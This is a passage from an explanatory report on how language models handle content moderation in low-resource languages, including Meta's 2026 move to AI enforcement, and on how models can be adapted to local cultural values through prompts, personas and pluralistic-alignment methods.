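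An automatic appeal may not correct such errors. In November 2023 Instagram removed a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. According to Quartz, Instagram based the removal on a classifier score and rejected the user's appeal the same way, without anyone viewing the video. Meta had still not restored its normal classifier cutoffs by December 11, according to the Oversight Board's decision, which is available from the legal database CYRILLA. The images, not the Arabic caption, probably triggered the removal.

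### How language models compare with classifiers

A language model can apply a rule in a language without having seen thousands of labelled violations in that language. The platform gives it the written rule, the post and perhaps the surrounding conversation, and asks for a decision with a reason. A model that understands Moroccan Arabic could recognize that two friends are joking about football even if nobody had labelled a similar comment. This is the main reason to expect better moderation in low-resource languages.

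*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested how well Llama, Qwen and other models with downloadable weights detect hate speech in eight languages other than English. On most collections of real posts, the models did worse than classifiers trained for the task. They did better than the classifiers on sentences written to test particular skills, which suggests that they adapt better to cases unlike the classifiers' training data. The most effective prompts differed between languages, so a platform that uses one English prompt for every market may lose accuracy. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

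The choice of test posts also affects how well moderation systems score. Tonneau and colleagues' *HateDay* (2025) used a random sample of posts from a single day on Twitter in 2022. Existing hate speech detection systems did much worse on this sample than on the usual research datasets, and did especially badly in non-European languages.

Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so false positives can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful, and a system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. The same system would look much better on a test set in which half the posts are hateful, because only about 5% of its flags would be wrong.

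### Meta's change in 2026

WYSU (2025) reported in May 2025 that Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its rules. On March 19, 2026, Meta announced a much larger shift, saying that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and use fewer outside vendors for enforcement. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta says they can also adapt to regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji, and that it can add capacity in any language as needed.

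The 98% is a share of people, not languages. The Oversight Board's co-chairs confused the two when they wrote in their response of "98% of the languages spoken by people online." The difference matters for small languages such as Quechua. Many Quechua speakers also speak Spanish, so Meta could count them as covered even if its systems understood no Quechua.

Covering a language also doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. Nicholas and Bhatia reported in 2023 that Meta's model detected harmful content in over 100 languages, but Meta now says it previously covered about 80. Meta may have counted differently, but a buyer or regulator can't learn much about accuracy from either number.

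In early results published with the announcement, Meta reported that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also cut user reports of accounts impersonating the most-impersonated celebrities by over 80% and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Detecting a fake celebrity account is quite different from deciding whether "I'll kill you" is a joke, and Meta did not break these results down by language.

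According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it consistently outperforms current methods. People still write the rules and monitor the systems. Users can appeal, but Meta did not promise that a person would review an appeal about a single comment.

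In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Other outlets disagree about when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and Social Media Today (2026) give it as the figure for June 2026.

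The later date is almost certainly right. In March 2026 Bloomberg wrote that Meta had "recently started testing" the tools, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company was only beginning to deploy them. Meta is therefore very unlikely to have replaced half of its human reviews with them in 2025.

The 90% figure also covers less than it may seem to. Social Media Today took it to mean virtually all content decisions, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes a plan to replace 90% of content moderation. The Decoder and heise online limit the figure to certain types of content. The figure is also a share of the work people used to do, and classifiers had already handled many posts without a reviewer.

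Meta trained the models on earlier decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers removed too many harmless posts in Palestinian Arabic, the models may have learned to do the same. Meta also switched from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark during the rollout. Results for Gemini in Tamil or Swahili would not show how well Muse Spark handles those languages, so Meta would have to test each language again.

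### Employees' criticism and Meta's reply

One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed harmless posts or made them less visible, and that oversight was too weak for such a fast rollout. Internal critics also said that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, according to heise online. Meta rejected this criticism and denied that it was making the change to save money. The *Financial Times* had reported that the change would save billions of dollars a year.

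Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the company's moderation systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up (summarized in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said users found it harder to get these mistakes corrected because some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and others no longer existed.

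Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that people can appeal. It also cited its latest tests, in which the systems on average made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. These were the same two figures Meta had given the *Financial Times* five months earlier, in June, even though the systems were taking over more of the work.

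The employees were anonymous, and some may fear for their own jobs. People who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong, and human reviewers made such mistakes too. But the employees' account is consistent with Meta's average, which can improve even if the models make more mistakes than reviewers in small languages.

Meta's other published error rate doesn't help either. In its reports for late 2025, Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram. That is a share of all content, most of which nobody would consider removing. If Meta removed 0.5% of all content, including 0.1% that was harmless, one in five removals would be wrong. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrong removals. Meta gives no figures by language, and most of these estimates date from before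 the new systems took over much of the work.

### What figures by language would have to show

To settle the dispute, Meta would need to have the language models and the reviewers they replace judge the same posts, then publish both groups' rates of wrong removals and missed violations for each language. For Arabic, it would need separate figures for the main dialects and for posts in Latin letters, because good results in formal Arabic could offset poor ones in Moroccan Arabic in a combined figure.

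Testing a model also requires deciding which answers are correct. If Meta treats its experienced reviewers' decisions as correct, a model that makes all the same decisions, including the errors, will get a perfect score. In a fairer test, several native speakers of the dialect who had no part in the original decisions would choose the correct answers, and the results would include how often they disagreed with each other.

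Measuring wrong removals takes fairly little work. If about 10% of removals in a language are wrong, reviewing a random sample of 400 removed posts is enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points, so even a small language could have its own figure.

Missed violations are harder to measure, because checkers have to look for them among posts that stayed up. On Facebook, violent and graphic content accounts for about 0.15% of what people view. To find 400 examples by random sampling, checkers would have to look at about 270,000 viewed posts in each language. Meta could reduce the work by picking posts that a model flags, but it would then overlook violations the model doesn't recognize.

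Meta plans to use AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the measuring system misses the same kinds of content as the moderation system, both could fail to detect a new Swahili code word. Meta would then report fewer violations in Swahili because its systems had become worse at finding them. Native speakers would need to check at least a sample of content in each language.

If the models did better than the reviewers on both measures in nearly every language, the employees' examples would be exceptions, and Meta would have a strong case for continuing. If the models did better in English and Spanish but worse in Tamil or Moroccan Arabic, Meta should keep reviewers for those languages. A model could also beat the reviewers in a language and still perform badly, for example if 25% of its removals were mistakes, compared with 30% for reviewers who don't know the dialect.

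### The Oversight Board's position

The Oversight Board supports the change with conditions. In March, four of its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that language models could improve moderation in low-resource languages if Meta's plans succeeded. They also hoped for fewer wrong removals, better explanations to users, and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material.

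They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which make the Casablanca comment hard to judge. They were also concerned about bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would be close to a breakdown by language, though two groups who share a language can still receive different treatment.

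On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models in content moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board will produce guidance for all companies, not only Meta. It asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and reviewers, how they perform in low-resource languages, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders can audit them.

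The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it may learn things that outside researchers can't. But the access is confidential, so the Board may not be able to publish error rates by language even if it sees them. Its general recommendations don't bind Meta. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. Meta can still refuse a recommendation after exploring it, as it did with BSR's proposal to track attacks on particular groups.

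### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to publish some content moderation figures by language. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Twice a year, these platforms must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what linguistic expertise those people have, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems in each language.

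These figures can show a shortage of staff. If a platform had 2,000 moderators for German and three for Maltese, it would have to report that. The figures are less useful for comparing accuracy, because the Act doesn't define how to measure it. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal, but many people never appeal, and that share doesn't include violations the system missed. The Act also doesn't require platforms to test language models and reviewers on the same posts.

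The Act gives users some protection in individual cases. A platform must give reasons for a removal, including whether it used automation to decide, and it can't leave complaints entirely to software. Someone who posted the football joke in Marseille instead of Casablanca could therefore insist on an appeal supervised by qualified staff, though the Act doesn't guarantee that those staff understand Moroccan Arabic. Because Arabic isn't one of the EU's 24 official languages, Meta also wouldn't have to publish how often its systems get such comments wrong, even those written in France.

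## Which local differences a global system should follow

GPT-4o's survey answers are close to Finland's and far from Jordan's. A company can't decide from this distance alone whether to reduce it, although many studies of cultural alignment treat the distance as an error and any reduction as an improvement. If a model treats Sunday as a weekend day in Jordan, the company should correct it, because offices there close on Fridays and Saturdays. But if most people in a country think men have a stronger claim to jobs than women, a lender that moves its model towards that view brings a prejudice into its loan decisions.

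### One rule everywhere

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, argue that developers should start from human rights. They say that AI researchers, most of whom work in Western institutions, often impose their own values on other societies without discussion. They recommend stating the values openly and choosing ones that many moral traditions already support, namely those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Its drafters included representatives of China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and there is evidence of support for its ideas in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought.

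Prabhakaran and colleagues respond to critics who call human rights a Western export. They concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights for political ends, but argue that people in the Global South helped build the system and have used it against both foreign powers and their own rulers. They also borrow the political theorist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which holds that rights are a minimum response to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere, and that each society can add to them in its own way.

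Human rights set a minimum, but they leave many decisions open, such as whether the marketplace should excuse a refund request that is two days late. Prabhakaran and colleagues call respect for rights necessary but not sufficient. Rights can also conflict, and some of them protect culture. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) treats AI as an expression of cultural rights, though not an unconditional one.

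A single model can apply different standards in different languages. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated them into seven languages and tested eleven models. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models were more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, now an old model, was the most extreme, scoring 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

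The translations were automatic, and newer models may be more consistent. But these shifts can't be counted as local adaptation, because nobody checked whether Hindi speakers hold the views the models expressed in Hindi.

### Adapting to each society

In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that people would agree on one system of ethics even with unlimited time and information. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together while people go on disagreeing about values. They therefore want communities to shape the rules of the AI systems they use.

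Their best argument uses the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" and "thick" morality. Thin principles, such as "be fair", sound the same everywhere. Thick principles specify what the thin ones mean, and they differ between societies. Fairness might mean equal shares, or shares according to need, effort or rank. A developer who builds "fairness" into a model has to choose one of these meanings, and will probably choose the one that seems obvious in their own society.

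Leibo and colleagues add that people can't easily tell which of their own rules matter for cooperation and which are mere custom, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval.

Deciding who counts as the community is hard. Women who apply for loans belong to their country as much as the men who think women shouldn't work. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that anything goes, and would require communities to respect "broader societal constraints". But they regard even the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that people have built and must defend, not a timeless truth. A lender would still need to know which constraints apply to a loan.

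### Representing several views

Developers usually train models towards an average of people's preferences, which treats disagreement as noise (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defines three ways for a model to represent that disagreement instead.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer to a question $x$. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable:

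$$W(x) = \{\,y \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every pair of a question and a reasonable answer, so $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to $x$. A *steerable* model answers from a specified perspective, such as that of a religion or a country. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Researchers have since worked on all three. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most work on cultural alignment as steering.

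These definitions suit advice better than decisions. An adviser can set out three views on whether an eldest child should take a job abroad, but a lender can't both approve and refuse a loan. A distributional model would be worse for lending. If 60% of a population would refuse a woman's application, the model would refuse it 60% of the time, and two women with identical files could get different answers by chance. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say this kind of model may be wrong for customer support.

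Steering produces a single decision, but someone must choose the perspectives, and a broad one such as "Jordanian" can reduce people to a stereotype. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) makes this objection to using nationality or survey values as a stand-in for culture. It can also be hard to tell whether steering has worked. In one decision-making area tested in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organization's own way of deciding.

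Sorensen and colleagues also describe a jury method, which is more useful for setting a rule. People score each option, and a formula combines the scores $j_1, \dots, j_n$:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula doesn't work, and the geometric mean takes its place. Suppose ten jurors score three ways of handling a post that eight of them find blasphemous:

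| Option | Eight offended jurors | Two other jurors | Average ($\alpha=0$) | Geometric mean ($\alpha=1$) | Lowest score ($\alpha=\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Show it behind a warning | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3 |

Removal scores best on the average, but the warning scores best on the other two measures. Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore decides how far a majority can override a minority, and surveying the jurors about the post can't settle that question. The method also assumes that a score of 6 means the same thing to everyone.

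### Facts, manners, law and moral rules

All three positions allow some local variation and set some limit on it. How much variation makes sense depends on what varies, and a single case can involve several kinds of difference:

| | Loan to a married woman | Post that many call blasphemous | Customer's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | What her stall earns | What the words mean to local readers | What is wrong with the product |
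| Manners | How the reply addresses her | How the platform words a notice | Titles and level of politeness |
| Law | Whether her husband must sign | Whether the post is an offence | How long the customer has to claim |
| Moral rules | Whether being a wife counts against her | Whether offence justifies removal | Whether a humble customer gets less |

The World Values Survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose that 60% of respondents in a country agree, and a married woman there wants a loan to stock a second stall. The lender can't use the survey result to predict whether she will repay, because it is about jobs. The model needs local facts, such as what she earns and whether the stall is in her name, but it has no reason to adopt the majority's opinion.

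The universal position is strong in this case because nearly every country has ratified the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which gives women the same right as men to bank loans. Some countries ratified it with reservations. Where custom expects a husband to guarantee his wife's loan, the marketplace can let any applicant offer a guarantor, but not require one only from wives. If the law requires the husband's signature, the company has to comply or stop lending there. If it complies, it should tell the wife that the law requires the signature.

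Prejudice can also affect a female stallholder's ability to repay a loan. If suppliers give men thirty days to pay but demand cash from women, her profits may be lower. A lender can fairly consider the profits in her own records. But if it rates her lower because women in general earn less, it penalizes her for other people's prejudice even when her stall does well.

The blasphemous post is harder, because words that seem ordinary in one country may deeply hurt a reader in another. Whatever rule the platform adopts, its model needs to recognize the offence. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the main treaty on civil and political rights, except where the speech incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Oversight Board also plans to use human rights standards as the basis for its guidance on moderating with language models. Under the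 universal position, the post stays up unless it incites such harm.

Removing a post because it offends most people in a country could stop a religious minority there from describing its faith. A defender of adaptation could argue that allowing the post forces one society's tolerance on another, but the minority belongs to the same society as the people it offends. A warning, or a setting that lets users hide such posts, protects offended readers without silencing the minority. If local law bans the post, the platform can block it in that country alone and tell users why. A shop could also set stricter rules for comments under its own products, since people can still speak elsewhere.

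As *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out, accepting many values need not mean treating every moral view as equally good, but where values directly conflict, a designer can't avoid making a moral choice. In content moderation, both leaving a post up and removing it are such choices.

A single global rule on forms of address makes little sense. Leibo and colleagues note that some societies value bluntness as honesty, while others expect indirectness and attention to rank. A reply that uses a customer's first name might seem friendly in Chicago but insulting in Seoul. Local manners are a sensible default, but the customer's own message is a better guide. A German customer who writes *du*, the informal "you", probably won't mind a reply that uses it too.

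Even manners can raise moral questions. A company should not let its model use respectful titles for men but not for women, or plainer forms of address for customers whose names suggest a low caste, even if some people might call that normal. A refund also should not depend on how politely someone asks.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly allows localization to change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of their facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

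Leibo and colleagues would object that any such sorting is itself cultural, since societies also differ on what counts as evidence. They are right that the boundaries are uncertain, but a company can ask the more practical question of what the affected person would lose if the system followed local practice. The loss is small when a customer gets the wrong title and can correct it in the next message, but large when a trader loses her stall because the system refused her a loan for being a wife.

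### Why a national average is a poor guide

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie tested how much a person's country determines whether models share that person's values. They took 47 questions on subjects such as trust, inequality, climate change and homosexuality from the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek answered each question 20 times in English. The researchers used each model's most common answer and dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

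For each person $p$, model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated an agreement score:

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

Here $a_{p,q}$ and $a_{m,q}$ are the person's and the model's answers to question $q$, and $R_q$ is the number of possible answers. If a person answers 4 and a model answers 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven possible answers, the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Averaging over the questions gives each person one score per model.

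The researchers then measured how well they could predict these scores from a person's country, from 15 social factors such as education, income, religion and age, and from both together. The figures below are the lowest and highest among the ten models.

| Information used | Variation in agreement explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8% |
| Country and all 15 social factors | 27.8% to 42.8% |

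Country alone explained at least about as much as the 15 social factors combined. Sweden had the highest average agreement and Bulgaria the lowest, a gap of 0.09. Differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers weighted each country's respondents to have the same social make-up, so this gap isn't simply due to Swedes being richer or better educated.

Nationality therefore matters, but even if it explains 27.8% of the variation, about 72% is between people who live in the same country. Some of that is noise from careless survey answers, but some follows a clear pattern. Models agreed more with people who were educated, financially comfortable or not religious. Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group, at 0.035 below the overall average. Agreement was also below average for people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority, and slightly below average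 for those with a non-Western immigrant background. Whether models agreed with younger or older people less depended on the model.

A company that moved its model towards the Bulgarian average might therefore serve the typical Bulgarian better without coming closer to the views of Bulgaria's Muslims. It is also unclear which average suits a woman who grew up in Lagos and now lives in Stockholm. Wightman and colleagues warn that a majority profile can hide minority views, including those of people who share no category that a survey records. For example, a Jordanian who supports gay rights would disagree with a model that perfectly matched the Jordanian average.

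How much country explains also depends on the questions. On 21 questions about basic personal values, such as security and tradition, country explained much less for most models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set may partly reflect each country's politics and media. Researchers who study human values also disagree about how much country matters. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units.

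The study covers only Europe and Israel, and a similar study in Africa or South Asia might find a different balance between country and social factors. Its single agreement score can't show which opinions two people share. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which can affect how their agreement differs between groups.

### Who decides

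At present, companies mostly decide which local differences their systems follow. *Culture in the Code* (2026) asks whether machine-learning researchers should have the authority to define human values for many different societies. People in Lagos or Casablanca did not elect these researchers, but a company has to choose some rule. If it publishes the rule, outsiders can criticize it and check whether the model follows it.

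Although a state seems to have a better claim because it makes the law, its government may want a model to adapt to the government's own views, which need not be those of its citizens. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a law that creates two official categories of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify, a model must conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The list comes from a presidential decree, not from a survey of Russians. Under the proposed procedure, accredited laboratories would test models against a benchmark of those values, and a ministry would make the final decision.

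These requirements take effect in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), and the government will be able to restrict official systems to the approved models. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) already require services to uphold "core socialist values". Such pressure also exists outside authoritarian states. *AI模型價值觀由誰定義？* (林, 2026) describes how the US federal government has tried to influence models' values through executive orders and purchasing rules.

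Companies may also adapt a model at a government's request. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42* that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the brother of the country's president. One person who worked on the project said the country hoped this version would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer its global version there, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

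OpenAI published its localization rules the same day as that report. Some of the rules, including a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance, cover every use of its models. The promises about facts and missing content apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version built for a government or the marketplace's own system.

Steering a model towards a government's side takes little effort. Samway and colleagues told models in one sentence to act as staunch defenders of government authority and social control, and the models became substantially more willing to endorse limits on rights. A company can reduce this risk by refusing private requests from officials and following published laws, which people can read and sometimes challenge in court.

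Users can make some of these choices themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes letting people adjust their own AI within limits set by communities, developers and larger institutions. That works well for forms of address, but not for a married woman's loan application, because she isn't the one giving the model instructions, and a lender who prefers to lend to men shouldn't be allowed to set the model to do so.

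The remaining option is to ask the people a rule affects. Shi and DiFranzo want marginalized language communities to help hold developers to account, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a jury could give extra weight to groups that a rule is likely to harm. For its loan rules, the marketplace could convene women who run stalls, including some it has refused loans, along with local loan officers and a lawyer. They could explain which records women keep and what a husband's signature means in practice. The marketplace should still not let the panel vote to treat wives as worse borrowers, even if most of its members would.

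## Adapting a model with prompts and local information

Once the marketplace has decided which local differences to follow, the cheapest way to apply them is to change the prompt for each case. The company can tell the model to answer as a person from a named country would, which researchers call cultural prompting. It can also add local facts, such as the Japanese rule on defective goods. Cultural prompting brings models' survey answers closer to those of people in most countries, but moves them further away for some. Decisions about loans, refunds and comments depend more on local facts. Adding those facts has shown promise, but only in small tests.

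### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues asked their ten survey questions again, this time naming a country in the prompt. For Jordan, they told each model that it was "an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan". They did this for 107 countries and territories and again measured the distance on the cultural map between each model's answers and the real ones.

The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4 and from 2.71 to 1.77 for GPT-4-turbo, but only from 3.35 to 2.83 for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Naming the country improved the match for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

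The averages hide very different results for individual countries, as these distances for GPT-4o show:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o imitated Jordanians far better than it imitated Finns. A company that named the country in its prompts in all 107 places would have seen no improvement, or a worse match with local people, in 31 of them.

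### Why naming a country can backfire

Nobody has established the cause, so the explanations here are conjecture. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o's default answers were already only 0.20 from Finland's, so almost any change would make the match worse. But that doesn't explain why the change was so large, or why Taiwan's distance grew from an already high 2.40.

A model told to answer as someone from a particular country may exaggerate what sets that country apart, because writing about a country tends to dwell on its differences. A model told to be Finnish might give the most secular and tolerant answer to every question, although real Finns disagree with each other. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) describes something similar in JEV, a model that returns calibrated decisions instead of generating text. It compared JEV's answers as an American and as a Saudi. In English, the answers differed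 mostly in the right direction, but JEV exaggerated how much the two countries differ in indulgence and misjudged their long-term orientation. Its total error was about 60% of the size of the real difference, compared with 100% for a model that treated the two countries as identical.

A model could also learn stereotypes that many people share. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites research from 2005 in which people agreed about national characters, but their descriptions didn't match the populations' average traits. The paper also raises the possibility that a model misreads which end of a numbered scale means "agree", and so gives the wrong answer even when it has accurate information about a country.

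### Whether newer models do better

A newer model doesn't always adapt better. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked six models to answer a 24-question survey as Americans or as Chinese people. They added up the differences between each model's scores and the country's real scores on six cultural dimensions, and counted a total of 120 or less as at least a loose match. GPT-4o came within 115 of China when told in English to answer as a Chinese person. The newer GPT-5 didn't come within 120 of China under any prompt, and neither did two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test covered only two countries, with 20 completed surveys for each model and prompt.

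*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and showed that the form of the prompt matters. The study compared four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 groups, each defined by a language and a country, such as Arabic speakers in Jordan. Each model answered in the local language under four conditions: the prompt named no country, said the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

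The researchers measured the improvement as

$$A = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

where $B$ is the model's answer to the plain English question, $R$ is its answer to the changed prompt, $H$ is the distribution of real people's answers, and $d$ is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prompt moved the model closer to the real answers.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
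|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked better than role-play for every model except Claude, for which the two worked equally well. This may help explain the results from Daryani and colleagues' four models, which had to predict how a whole population would divide. Their predictions moved at least halfway towards the real countries when the prompt named those countries. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

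The gains are modest. GPT-5.4's distance from real answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But no single answer can match a divided population. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that answers "yes" is still 0.38 away.

Countries far from the models' default position again gained the most. GPT-5.4's prediction scores averaged 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, compared with 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's answers for those last two countries got slightly worse. Models did best on religion and worse on democracy and trust in institutions. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

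A prompt can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, answers to prompts with "I am from…" differed from answers to plain English prompts by 0.15 to 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, but were at most 0.04 closer to those of real people. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, a sentence giving the user's country shifted the advice by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, but the audit's benchmark is too unreliable to show whether the advice became more suitable. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models could describe a country's gender patterns when asked directly, but leaned towards men when they wrote media content in Hindi, Yoruba or Swahili. Companies should therefore test a prompt on the task they will use it for.

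### Letting software write the prompt

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test on five models with downloadable weights. It compared the line "You are a citizen of", followed by the country's name, with instructions produced by a program called DSPy. A language model proposes instructions, and DSPy tries them on some countries and keeps the one that brings the answers closest to the surveys. The researchers then tested that instruction on countries DSPy had not used.

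| Model | No country | Plain line | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The tuned column shows the set-up that did best overall of the four tested. It beat the plain line for four models but made Llama 3.3 worse. The other set-ups brought smaller gains, or none for some models. The software tuned the instructions to reduce distance on a two-axis map, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model would handle a complaint from Jordan any better.

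### Personas built from real survey answers

Abels and colleagues replaced the country label with descriptions of individual people. They took a real respondent's answers to the ten map questions and had a model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". A second model read the ten sentences and answered 35 other survey questions as that person. The researchers repeated this for many respondents and averaged the results.

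One study tested twelve models on ten countries, nine of which lie at the edges of the cultural map. Personas that described a person's views predicted national averages better than country prompts did for most combinations of model and country, and countries such as Ghana gained most. Adding the person's nationality to these descriptions made only a modest difference. The descriptions worked better when they guarded against wider inferences, for example by not implying that someone who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything.

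The simulated populations were still too uniform, so Abels and colleagues spread the answers out without moving the average. If the model gives option $k$, with value $r_k$, a probability of $p_k$, the corrected probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and $\beta$ restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 1%, 81%, 9% and 9%, for an average of 2.26. Flattening with $T = 2$ gives 6%, 56%, 19% and 19%, which raises the average to 2.50. The second factor then changes the probabilities to about 10%, 64%, 15% and 11%. The average is 2.26 again, but the variance has risen from 0.39 to 0.61. The researchers chose $T$ for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected answers were about as varied as real ones.

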